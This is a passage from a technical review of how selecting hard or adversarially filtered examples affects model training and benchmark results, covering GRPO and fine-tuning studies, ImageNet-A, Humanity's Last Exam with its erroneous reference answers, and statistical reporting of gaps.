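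This is weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues' explanation than it may seem. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can't use a problem the model never solves, because it has no correct answer to train on. The 34 hardest of the 100 problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers, so most of the hard data was missing before Chaudhry applied his filter. But in Lu and colleagues' experiment, hard images came with labels the model had never produced. Together, the results suggest that GRPO has advantages beyond its choice of questions, such as learning from wrong answers, but they don't contradict the finding that training on supplied answers to hard questions can do harm.

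### What counts as hard

A model may be able to solve a question even if it fails eight times in a row. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing all eight tries. During GRPO, a new group of eight answers has a 34% chance of including at least one correct answer. For a question that the model solves 0.1% of the time, that chance is 0.8%. GRPO can therefore learn from the first question fairly often but almost never from the second, even though both would usually count as hard.

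This may explain why the two GRPO studies disagree. In a related test by Pikus and colleagues, models succeeded in fewer than a quarter of their tries on 34% to 41% of the GSM8K questions. The hardest tenth may therefore have been mostly questions that the models had failed every time. Yet these were school problems, and the models gave both right and wrong answers in about a third of the training steps. Such questions were evidently within their reach, unlike many in the second study.

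Whether a stronger model can solve a question may be a better sign of the question's value for training. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided a set of mathematics questions into eight equal-sized subsets by how often a 1.7B student and a 4B teacher solved them in 32 tries. They trained the student on each subset with GRPO or on-policy distillation and tested it on problems from other competitions.

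GRPO's final accuracy on these competitions ranged from 11.9% to 20.5%, depending on the subset, while distillation's stayed between 15% and 18%. GRPO did worse than distillation only on the three subsets where the teacher was weakest. It did better on questions that the student had never solved if the teacher solved more than 30% of them on average. Questions that neither model ever solves may be too difficult for the student or have wrong answer keys.

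"Hard" had a different meaning for the translation model. Hard examples were those it got wrong without a glossary, but in training the input included a glossary with the right term. Liao and Melero point out that the model can get easy examples right without using the glossary, so ignoring it is a shortcut that works on all of them. The shortcut fails on hard examples, much as relying on the background fails when a classifier is shown waterbirds on land.

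The effect of difficulty also depends on what other data the model trains on. In *Learning from Less* (2026), GRPO training on 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty worked as well as training on up to 500 easy ones, even when the model was tested on easy problems. Chaudhry also found an advantage for mixed problems, of 4.4 points, but the results varied too much between training runs to meet the standard he had set in advance.

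### Who wrote the answers

SFT on a hard question requires a solution from another source, and a small model may be unable to learn from an expert's solution. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K questions with solutions written by the much larger Qwen-Plus. The total length of the solutions was the same in every training set. Training only on hard questions, which the small model solved less than 25% of the time, gave the smallest improvement. A random mixture did better, and medium questions followed by hard ones did best.

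He and colleagues blame the solutions, which were often long and skipped steps, rather than the questions. They therefore had a larger model rewrite the solutions, adding missing steps and shortening or removing unimportant ones. Training order also mattered, since hard questions gave the worst results when used alone but helped when used after medium ones. But long solutions can't explain the harm in Lu and colleagues' image experiment, where each answer was a single word.

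Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested the effect of the training answers more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and evaluated it on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and understanding several languages. GRPO raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT helped more when the correct answers came from the GRPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B than when they came from the larger Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70% answers from the GRPO-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better than either alone. Training on answers close to what the model would write itself therefore seems to carry over better to other tasks.

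Hou and colleagues also removed the questions that GRPO had never solved, which left about 10,000 of roughly 15,000. Scores on the other tasks improved, as Lu and colleagues would predict, but the main comparison has no control trained on a random 10,000 questions. Hou and colleagues later gave the SFT model as many answers per question as GRPO had used, which increased the training set to about 138,000 answers, 98,000 of them wrong. This must have brought back the unsolved questions, with only wrong answers. Yet scores on the other tasks rose again, to about the level of GRPO. The unsolved questions therefore can't have been very harmful in themselves, although the much larger training set may have outweighed any harm they did.

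### Distance from the test data

Training on hard examples can do harm that appears only when the test data differ from the training data. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on hard images hurt performance on paintings and unusual photographs but not on ImageNet. Pikus and colleagues measured most of their gains on questions from the same dataset as the training questions, so their results don't contradict that finding.

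They ran one OOD test, on 15 much harder competition problems. Qwen3-4B solved five of these (33.3%) in at least one of eight tries before training, and six (40.0%) after training on the hardest tenth of examples. A difference of one problem is far too small to support their conclusion that hard examples improve OOD performance.

The translation test used new translation directions but tested the same behaviour as the training data. A model that has learned to look up terms in a glossary can do so in any language it knows. Kordi and colleagues' tests stayed within one dataset, yet a difference in difficulty alone cancelled the benefit of training.

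Some OOD scores also depend on whether a model finishes its answer in the expected form. In Hou and colleagues' study, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B. Most of these questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The model must usually have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. The untrained model scored 9.2% and the GRPO-trained one 45.7%. This test accounts for 3 of the 10 points that GRPO added to the twelve-task average, and some of that gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. Chaudhry tested GRPO-trained models on counting problems that were longer than those in training. Between 20% and 55% of their answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong, so he drew no conclusion about OOD performance.

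## Comparisons of many models on adversarially selected test sets

Training experiments take a lot of compute, so some researchers instead test many already trained models on the same hard test set. This shows how much accuracy usually drops, whether the models that do best on ordinary data also do best on hard data, and whether any model does better on hard data than its accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

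A comparison of many models can't show why one does better, because the models differ in several ways at once. Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers and found that the most robust of the accurate ones had mostly trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set. But these classifiers also differed in design and training method. Two of them had trained on the same Google collection of 300 million images, yet their effective robustness (out-of-distribution accuracy above what in-distribution accuracy predicts) was +1.1 and −0.23 points.

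Taori and colleagues tested the effect of data quantity alone by training classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, the smallest with one in 32 of the images. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change, and reducing the number of classes didn't change it either. More images of the same kind therefore don't explain the advantage, at least at this scale. More varied images might explain it, as Fang and colleagues later concluded about CLIP.

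None of the 204 classifiers was trained with DRO, because Taori and colleagues knew of no such models for ImageNet. Their comparison therefore provides no evidence for or against training on worst-case slices.

### Ordinary dataset shifts

On test sets built without adversarial filtering, ID accuracy closely predicted OOD accuracy. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, and r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which has photos of objects in many different scenes.

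Of the 204 classifiers, 86 used a special method for robustness, such as training on perturbed images. On these datasets, most of them were no more accurate than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. Among the most accurate classifiers, even the extra training data helped only a little. The best result on ImageNetV2 was a drop of 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 points predicted by the trend.

Robustness to altered images also poorly predicted robustness on new images. Across the classifiers with special methods or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to blur, noise and similar corruptions, and at −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations.

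### The bend on ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy changes sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance level for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A.

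The selection alone can produce such a bend. Suppose all models agree on which images are easy, so that a model with accuracy a classifies the easiest share a of them correctly. A filter model with accuracy f then leaves only the hardest share, 1 − f. A model that is no more accurate than the filter model gets none of these right, and a more accurate one gets

(a − f) / (1 − f)

of them right. If f is 90%, models with ordinary accuracies of 85% and 90% both score 0% on the selected images. A model with 92% scores 20%, and one with 95% scores 50%. Each point of ordinary accuracy above 90% is worth ten points on the selected set, although nothing about the models changes at 90%. With a more accurate filter model, the bend would come later and the rise after it would be steeper.

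Real models agree only partly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. If the models' errors were unrelated, a model with 85% ordinary accuracy would also score 85% on the selected images, and there would be no bend. The observed bend is evidence that classifiers share many of their errors.

A low first score on a filtered test set is thus a poor measure of how hard the set will be for later models. On ImageNetV2 the initial drop was much smaller, but newer models reduced it slowly. Taori and colleagues give SWAG, a filtered test of common sense about everyday situations, as another example of a low first score that rose quickly. The best model scored 59% when SWAG came out, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, BERT scored 86%.

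More recently, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored about 41% on ImageNet-A in the 2026 fine-tuning experiment described earlier. That experiment was designed to compare training methods, not to get the highest possible score, so the best current models may do much better.

### How general the linear trend is

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the linear trend in many more settings, with over 3,000 trained models. It used a transformation similar to the logit and measured how well a straight line fitted the results. CIFAR-10, in the first two rows of the table, is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

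| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
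| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using between 1% and 80% of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

But the trend was weak or absent for some kinds of image noise and for Camelyon17, the tumour slides from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this variation.

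On some datasets the trend even reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks for one to ten epochs. The networks had been trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points. For nearly all ten, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues covered a wider range by also training sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features. In these sets, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy at first, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

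A shortcut can produce this inverse pattern, because models that rely on it more gain ID accuracy but lose OOD accuracy when it misleads them on the new data. Teney and colleagues proved that this can happen even in linear regression. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

Earlier studies could easily have missed these patterns. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models that had trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. A study that keeps only the models with the best ID accuracy would miss the trade-off for the same reason.

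The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ID accuracy varied widely, and across such a range, models with higher ID accuracy are usually also more accurate on shifted data. Teney and colleagues looked mostly at versions of one network whose ID accuracy was already high. A developer can usually rely on ID accuracy to choose between an old network and a much more accurate new one, but may not be able to rely on it to decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common the inverse pattern is.

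More recent evidence also suggests that the trend is least reliable when shortcuts are involved. In the comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, models with similar ImageNet accuracy could differ greatly on their worst UrbanCars group. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how well a model will do on OOD data. The methods failed on datasets whose subpopulations had a strong misleading cue. On the individual categories of PACS, which are also subpopulations but have no such cue, the predictions ranked results fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. *ODP-Bench* provides only indirect evidence about the linear trend, because it studied prediction methods.

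Selecting test examples can also produce a falling trend. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work that found a subset of CIFAR-10 on which classifiers that are more accurate overall do worse. The choice of test examples can therefore reverse the ranking of models.

### Eighteen filter models on four tasks

ImageNet-A has one filter model, so it can't show how much the results depend on the choice of filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests 18 language models and also uses each one as a filter model. The tasks are MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

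Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite, which removes examples that simple classifiers usually get right, to filter only the test data. They trained the simple classifiers on the filter model's features for training examples, then removed the test examples that these classifiers reliably got right. For most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the test examples. They trained the evaluated models separately from the filter models, even when both started from the same pretrained network.

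Filtering with stronger models generally produced harder test sets. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest filter model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels. The drop was smaller on the two common-sense tests, where most models still did far better than guessing.

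The ranking of the models also changed from one filter model to the next, especially on MultiNLI and SNLI. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. With the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on these two tasks. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart. With 1,000 test examples, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a slightly different sample could reorder many of the models. The strongest models were close together even before filtering, with the top five on MultiNLI scoring between 89.8% and 90.8%.

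Models did worse on test sets that their own pretrained network had filtered, and chance can't explain the drop. Almost all of them fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and none rose. Those that didn't fall were the weakest models, already at or near the bottom. Comparing a filter model with its competitors on such a test set is therefore unfair to the filter model.

The weakest models, by contrast, did slightly better on three of the four tasks as the filter models became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak filter model leaves in many examples that contradict those shortcuts, and other weak models get them wrong. A stronger filter model gets these examples right, so filtering removes them from the test set.

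Stronger filter models also left examples with lower average agreement among annotators about the label. Five annotators had labelled each MultiNLI and SNLI test example, and the datasets include only examples on which at least three agreed. Agreement was high on the examples removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. The remaining examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures.

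If the labels are truly disputed, accuracy is the wrong measure, because a model that agrees with two annotators out of five counts as wrong. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and testing whether models can predict the distribution of people's answers. They also suggest filtering with several models together. This might be fairer to each model, but it would take more computation and would still select disputed examples.

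Tests that people wrote to fool a model showed similar effects, although there were too few for firm conclusions. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models did better than guessing. RoBERTa-large, the kind of model that the writers had tried to fool in those rounds, did markedly worse than guessing. If the examples were simply hard, a model would score near 33%, the rate expected from guessing. A score well below that is a sign that the writers selected for the model's particular mistakes.

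### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it because leading models already scored over 90% on older tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were chosen.

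1. An expert wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and a full solution. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.
2. Four models attempted it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Two other versions of o1 also attempted questions without images.
3. If the question required an exact answer, it passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, because that might be a lucky guess.
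4. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve the questions that passed, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice.

The models attempted questions more than 70,000 times, and about 13,000 questions went on to the reviewers. Phan and colleagues report scores from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, even though they had been used to filter out questions they could answer. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it sometimes solves a question that it failed during selection. Phan and colleagues deliberately kept such questions, and they warn that small differences near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The selection also makes some comparisons unfair. o3-mini scored 5.4 points more than o1, but o1 was used to select the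 questions and o3-mini was not.

### Wrong reference answers

Like other ways of selecting hard examples, HLE's filter favours questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. Reviewers must then find these errors, which is difficult when the questions are at the limit of expert knowledge. HLE's reviewers did not have to check a full solution if it would take more than five minutes. The organisers later offered rewards for reported errors and had students work through a sample of questions. After two audits of 200 questions each, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decisive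 source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions affected only the written solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a piece if both were the same model. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because of small numerical differences in the hardware's computations. The correct theoretical answer is exactly 100%, so a model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong.

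Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
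| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so roughly a quarter of the text-only questions must have had a change that affected scoring. This is more than the organisers' 15.4%, but the two figures measure different things because Zhai and colleagues also corrected faulty notation and missing information.

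After the revisions, every model did better on the changed questions than on the whole set. This would be expected if many of those questions had passed the filter because their reference answers were wrong, not because they were hard. But the revisions may also have favoured the answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence, although experts made the final decisions.

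The errors affected the scores much more than the ranking. The revisions broke a tie but otherwise left the seven models in the same order. However, the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

### How fast scores rose

The best score on HLE rose from 13.4% (Phan et al., 2025) to 40.4% (Zhai et al., February 2026). By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, had replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from HLE's organisers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. The company's description of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists the original HLE among its "Legacy Evaluations".

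These scores don't form a single series, because HLE-Diamond has different questions. Corrections alone raised scores on the original set by 8 to 12 points. Selection also made the first scores artificially low, as it did for ImageNet-A. But models have clearly become much better at such questions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each answered 78% of HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions correctly, and 58% and 50% of its knowledge questions, respectively.

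Newer tests use other selection rules. For CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. This lowers all seven models' scores but can't change their ranking on those attempts, because each model loses the same 30 correct answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 questions. A model with that score that also solved the 30 removed questions would score 84% on the full set.

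*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions, each of which passed if at most three of five models solved it. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. To catch wrong reference answers, the original authors rechecked every question that no model had solved.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses prompts that are easy for people. One criterion was that a leading model's failure should be surprising, such as miscounting the coffee mugs in a picture. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required four successes within a family of related prompts. Four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so most of that drop comes from requiring four successes. Visual perception accounted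 for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

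## Selection artefacts and how to report a gap

Selecting examples by a model's errors can create a gap, or close one, while every model stays exactly as robust as before.

### Errors that disappear on retraining

Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 test items wrong. It would fail on 500 of these however many times it was retrained. The other 500 errors depend on the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. A copy retrained with a different seed also makes 1,000 errors, but about 500 of them are on items that the first model got right.

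| Test items | First model | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| The 1,000 that the first model got wrong | 0% | 50% |
| The other 9,000 | 100% | 94.4% |
| Difference between the two parts | 100 points | 44.4 points |

The copy seems to have gained 50 points on hard items and closed more than half of the gap. If the researchers had also changed the training method, they would probably attribute the gain to the new method.

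When two networks are trained in the same way, the second can realistically get half of the first one's errors right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier findings that two such networks disagree on about as many examples as either gets wrong. In a task with two classes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each has an error rate e, and both are wrong on a share b of the examples, then 2(e − b) = e. So b = e/2, and the second network is right on half of the examples the first gets wrong. With more classes, two wrong answers can also disagree, so the share is at most half.

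Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The networks classified one test image correctly 36% of the time and another 61% of the time, and success on one was almost unrelated to success on the other. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Under distribution shift, however, the runs differed in their real accuracy, so one run per method is not enough for an out-of-distribution comparison.

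Language models can produce the artefact without any retraining, because they sample their answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 competition problems, and the model never solved 25 of them. When they sampled another 128 answers per problem, the same model solved 7 of the 25. If the model had been trained between the two rounds, it would have seemed to learn 28% of the problems it previously couldn't solve.

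Requiring two correct answers in 128 would exclude all seven, since each had exactly one, but the untrained model can also pass this stricter test by chance. In 110 comparisons between evaluations of that model, 5.8% of the unsolved problems passed. Xu and colleagues instead pool many evaluations of the untrained model and test each problem against that baseline. In some of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, a question counts as hard if a model fails it eight times, which is a much weaker filter than 128 failures.

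### Selecting with some models and measuring with others

Phang and colleagues recommend against measuring an adversarial dataset's difficulty with the models used to build it. In the example above, researchers could select the 1,000 items with the first model, then compare an ordinary copy with one trained using the method being tested. If the copies score 50% and 58%, the method has gained 8 points, not 58.

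Retraining the model with a new seed removes the artefact but not the weaknesses that all copies of the model share. Models do especially badly on test sets filtered with their own pretrained network, so the filter model should be built on a different pretrained network from the model being tested.

Using several filter models also makes the selection less dependent on chance. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2022) scored training examples by their importance for fairness, and the top 10% selected with a single seed overlapped by only a little over 60% with the top 10% selected from the average of five seeds. In the example with 10,000 items, each of the 9,500 items that are not hard for every copy has about a 5% chance of an error. Three copies would all fail on only one or two of these, so a slice of shared errors would consist almost entirely of the 500 hard items. Real data separate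 less cleanly, because many items, like Jordan's two images, have a substantial chance of being classified either correctly or incorrectly.

The same principle applies to choosing models. A validation score is unbiased for a model fixed in advance but too high on average for the best of many candidates (*BRIDGE*, 2026). One remedy is cross-fitting, which uses separate data for selection and evaluation. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) splits the data by time, selecting a subset of programming tasks using past runs and evaluating it only on later runs.

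### Leakage between hard training and test slices

A common design is to select one hard slice, train on a random half of it and test on the other. No example appears in both halves, but both contain artefacts of the same selection.

Suppose a pool contains 900 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and 100 in which the backgrounds are swapped. A filter model that relies on the background gets only those 100 wrong. A second model that trains on 50 of them can learn to label any animal on sand a cow and any animal on grass a camel. It would then score 100% on the other 50 but 10% on the whole pool.

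Hard slices can also share label frequencies, as in the filtered SNLI, or giveaway wording, as in the later rounds of ANLI. They can also share near-duplicates, since one burst from a camera trap can supply images to both halves. Dividing the pool by camera before selection prevents this overlap. It doesn't remove patterns that the selection rule creates, so researchers also need to test on ordinary data and on a shift they did not use for selection.

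Even without hard selection, a held-out part of the same dataset can be a weak test. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on either the training questions or the test questions of a benchmark. On the MATH test questions, both versions scored 74.0%, up from 68.8% before training. On GSM8K, they scored 91.7% and 91.9%, up from 88.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two parts of each benchmark are too alike. Another possibility is that GRPO mostly strengthened skills the model already had, which training on either set would do. Either way, the ordinary test score would not show how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

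### Choosing the result that looks best

The drop in accuracy varies so much between splits that someone who tries several and reports only one can make the same model look robust or fragile, perhaps without intending to. Larson and Shah recommend using more than one splitting method and reporting how dissimilar the two parts of each split are alongside the accuracy.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows the same freedom in fairness research, where a few evaluation decisions combined to give 28 ways to score any one model. It proposes a multiverse analysis, which reports results under every combination.

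When researchers keep the best of many candidates, they can calculate how large a gain to expect from chance alone. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for programs that search for better prompts. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, where a group's accuracy is the average of its accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. They resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was better than the original on average, and recorded the largest remaining gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so the observed gain of 1.9 is no evidence of improvement.

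Chance alone can produce an even larger gain on a small validation set. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) simulated scoring 20 candidates, none better than the original, on 50 mathematics problems. The best candidate's gain had a median of 6.2 points and was at least 9.8 points in 5% of simulations.

The choice of groups also affects whether a gain is significant. Marchenko and Somov compared 22 optimised prompts on MultiNLI and found 17 significant gains on the full test set. When they divided the same examples into ten random groups and used worst-group accuracy, none of the gains was significant, because each group had only a tenth of the data.

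Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. One prompt for detecting toxic comments raised accuracy in Amharic, initially the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points (again averaging the accuracy on toxic and harmless comments). German then became the worst, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend also reporting the initially worst group's gain and testing on a second model. None of their four significant gains on an initially worst group held on either of two other language models, and two of the prompts made one or both of those models significantly worse.

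### Intervals for small slices

If a model gets 120 of 200 hard examples right, its accuracy is 60% with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from 53% to 67%. Narrowing it to two points either way would take about 2,300 examples.

This formula fails near 0% and 100%. A model that gets none of 200 examples right would have an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which Xu and colleagues use, runs from 0% to 1.9% in that case. For 120 correct out of 200, the two methods give almost the same interval.

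Now suppose that training raises the score from 120 to 132, a gain of 6 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval from −3.4 to +15.4 points. But both models answered the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ matter. If the new model gained 21 and lost 9, the variance of the difference is

[(21 + 9) − (21 − 9)² / 200] / 200²,

and the interval is +0.7 to +11.3 points. Publishing each model's answers to each question lets others do this calculation.

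These intervals account for the choice of test examples but not for random variation between training or evaluation runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. One of its test sets has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by about 3 points.

### Averages that depend on the mix of test examples

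In the earlier group DRO example, the shortcut model had the higher average accuracy when the rare group made up 5% of the data and the lower when it made up half. Changing the mix of easy and hard questions can reverse a ranking in the same way.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, derive a limit on how far such a comparison can shift. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, using item response theory. Let D_B be the difference between two models' scores on the benchmark and D_μ the difference under the mix of difficulties that matters to the user. Then

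|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L · W,

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two mixes and L is the most that the difference between the models can change per unit of difficulty.

For MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, W is 0.164 when the mix of interest is uniform. If L is 0.2, the two differences can be at most 3.3 points apart, so a lead of more than 3.3 points can't reverse. A hard slice is much further from ordinary use. If its average difficulty is 0.9 and that of ordinary use is 0.4, W is at least 0.5, and with the same L the limit is at least 10 points.

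Ten of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined were at least 0.1 away from a uniform mix. They propose the uniform mix as a neutral default when nothing is known about the intended use. But it isn't fully neutral, because they rescale each benchmark separately, so a difficulty of 0.5 can mean different things on different benchmarks.

An average also can't reflect changes in performance at difficulty levels where the test has no questions. In AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the largest stretch without questions covers 22% of the difficulty scale. A hard slice has no easy questions, so it can't show whether training on hard examples made a model worse at easy ones.

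Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, study uneven subjects instead of uneven difficulty. They group a benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responds to them. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ and its average accuracy is μ, the group gets a weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²),

where b controls how fast the weight falls as a group's accuracy moves away from the average. Their measure, HARMONY, is the entropy of these weights divided by its maximum,

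H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

for k groups. It is 1 when all groups have the same size and accuracy. Removing similar questions from overrepresented groups changed average accuracy substantially on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark with low HARMONY, but much less on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY beside accuracy, but a low value does not prove that average accuracy is misleading. If three groups make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the questions, HARMONY is only 0.58 even when the model is equally accurate on all three. The accuracy on each group is therefore still worth reporting.

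### Performance as a curve over the degree of shift

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of GRPO depends on how far the test questions are from the training questions. They embedded 44,785 mathematics problems, trained on 2,000 from the centre of one cluster, and sorted the rest into five bins by distance from those 2,000. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on 80 problems from each bin.

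| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

For the 7B model, the average over the five bins is +3.5 points, which would hide the loss on the farthest problems. That loss is uncertain, because 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80. If training changed the result on 15% of the problems, the interval would be about ±8.5 points. The steady decline across bins is better evidence than any single bin, since five unrelated numbers would fall in this order only once in 120 times. But the two models were tested on the same problems, so their results aren't independent evidence.

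A curve needs a measure of distance, and many shifts differ in kind as well as degree. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, divided about 45,000 traffic scenarios in three ways, holding out those with the most irrelevant road users, the most safety-critical situations or unusual road layouts. They trained models to predict how vehicles will move and scored each model against two references. For each measure of error, they calculated

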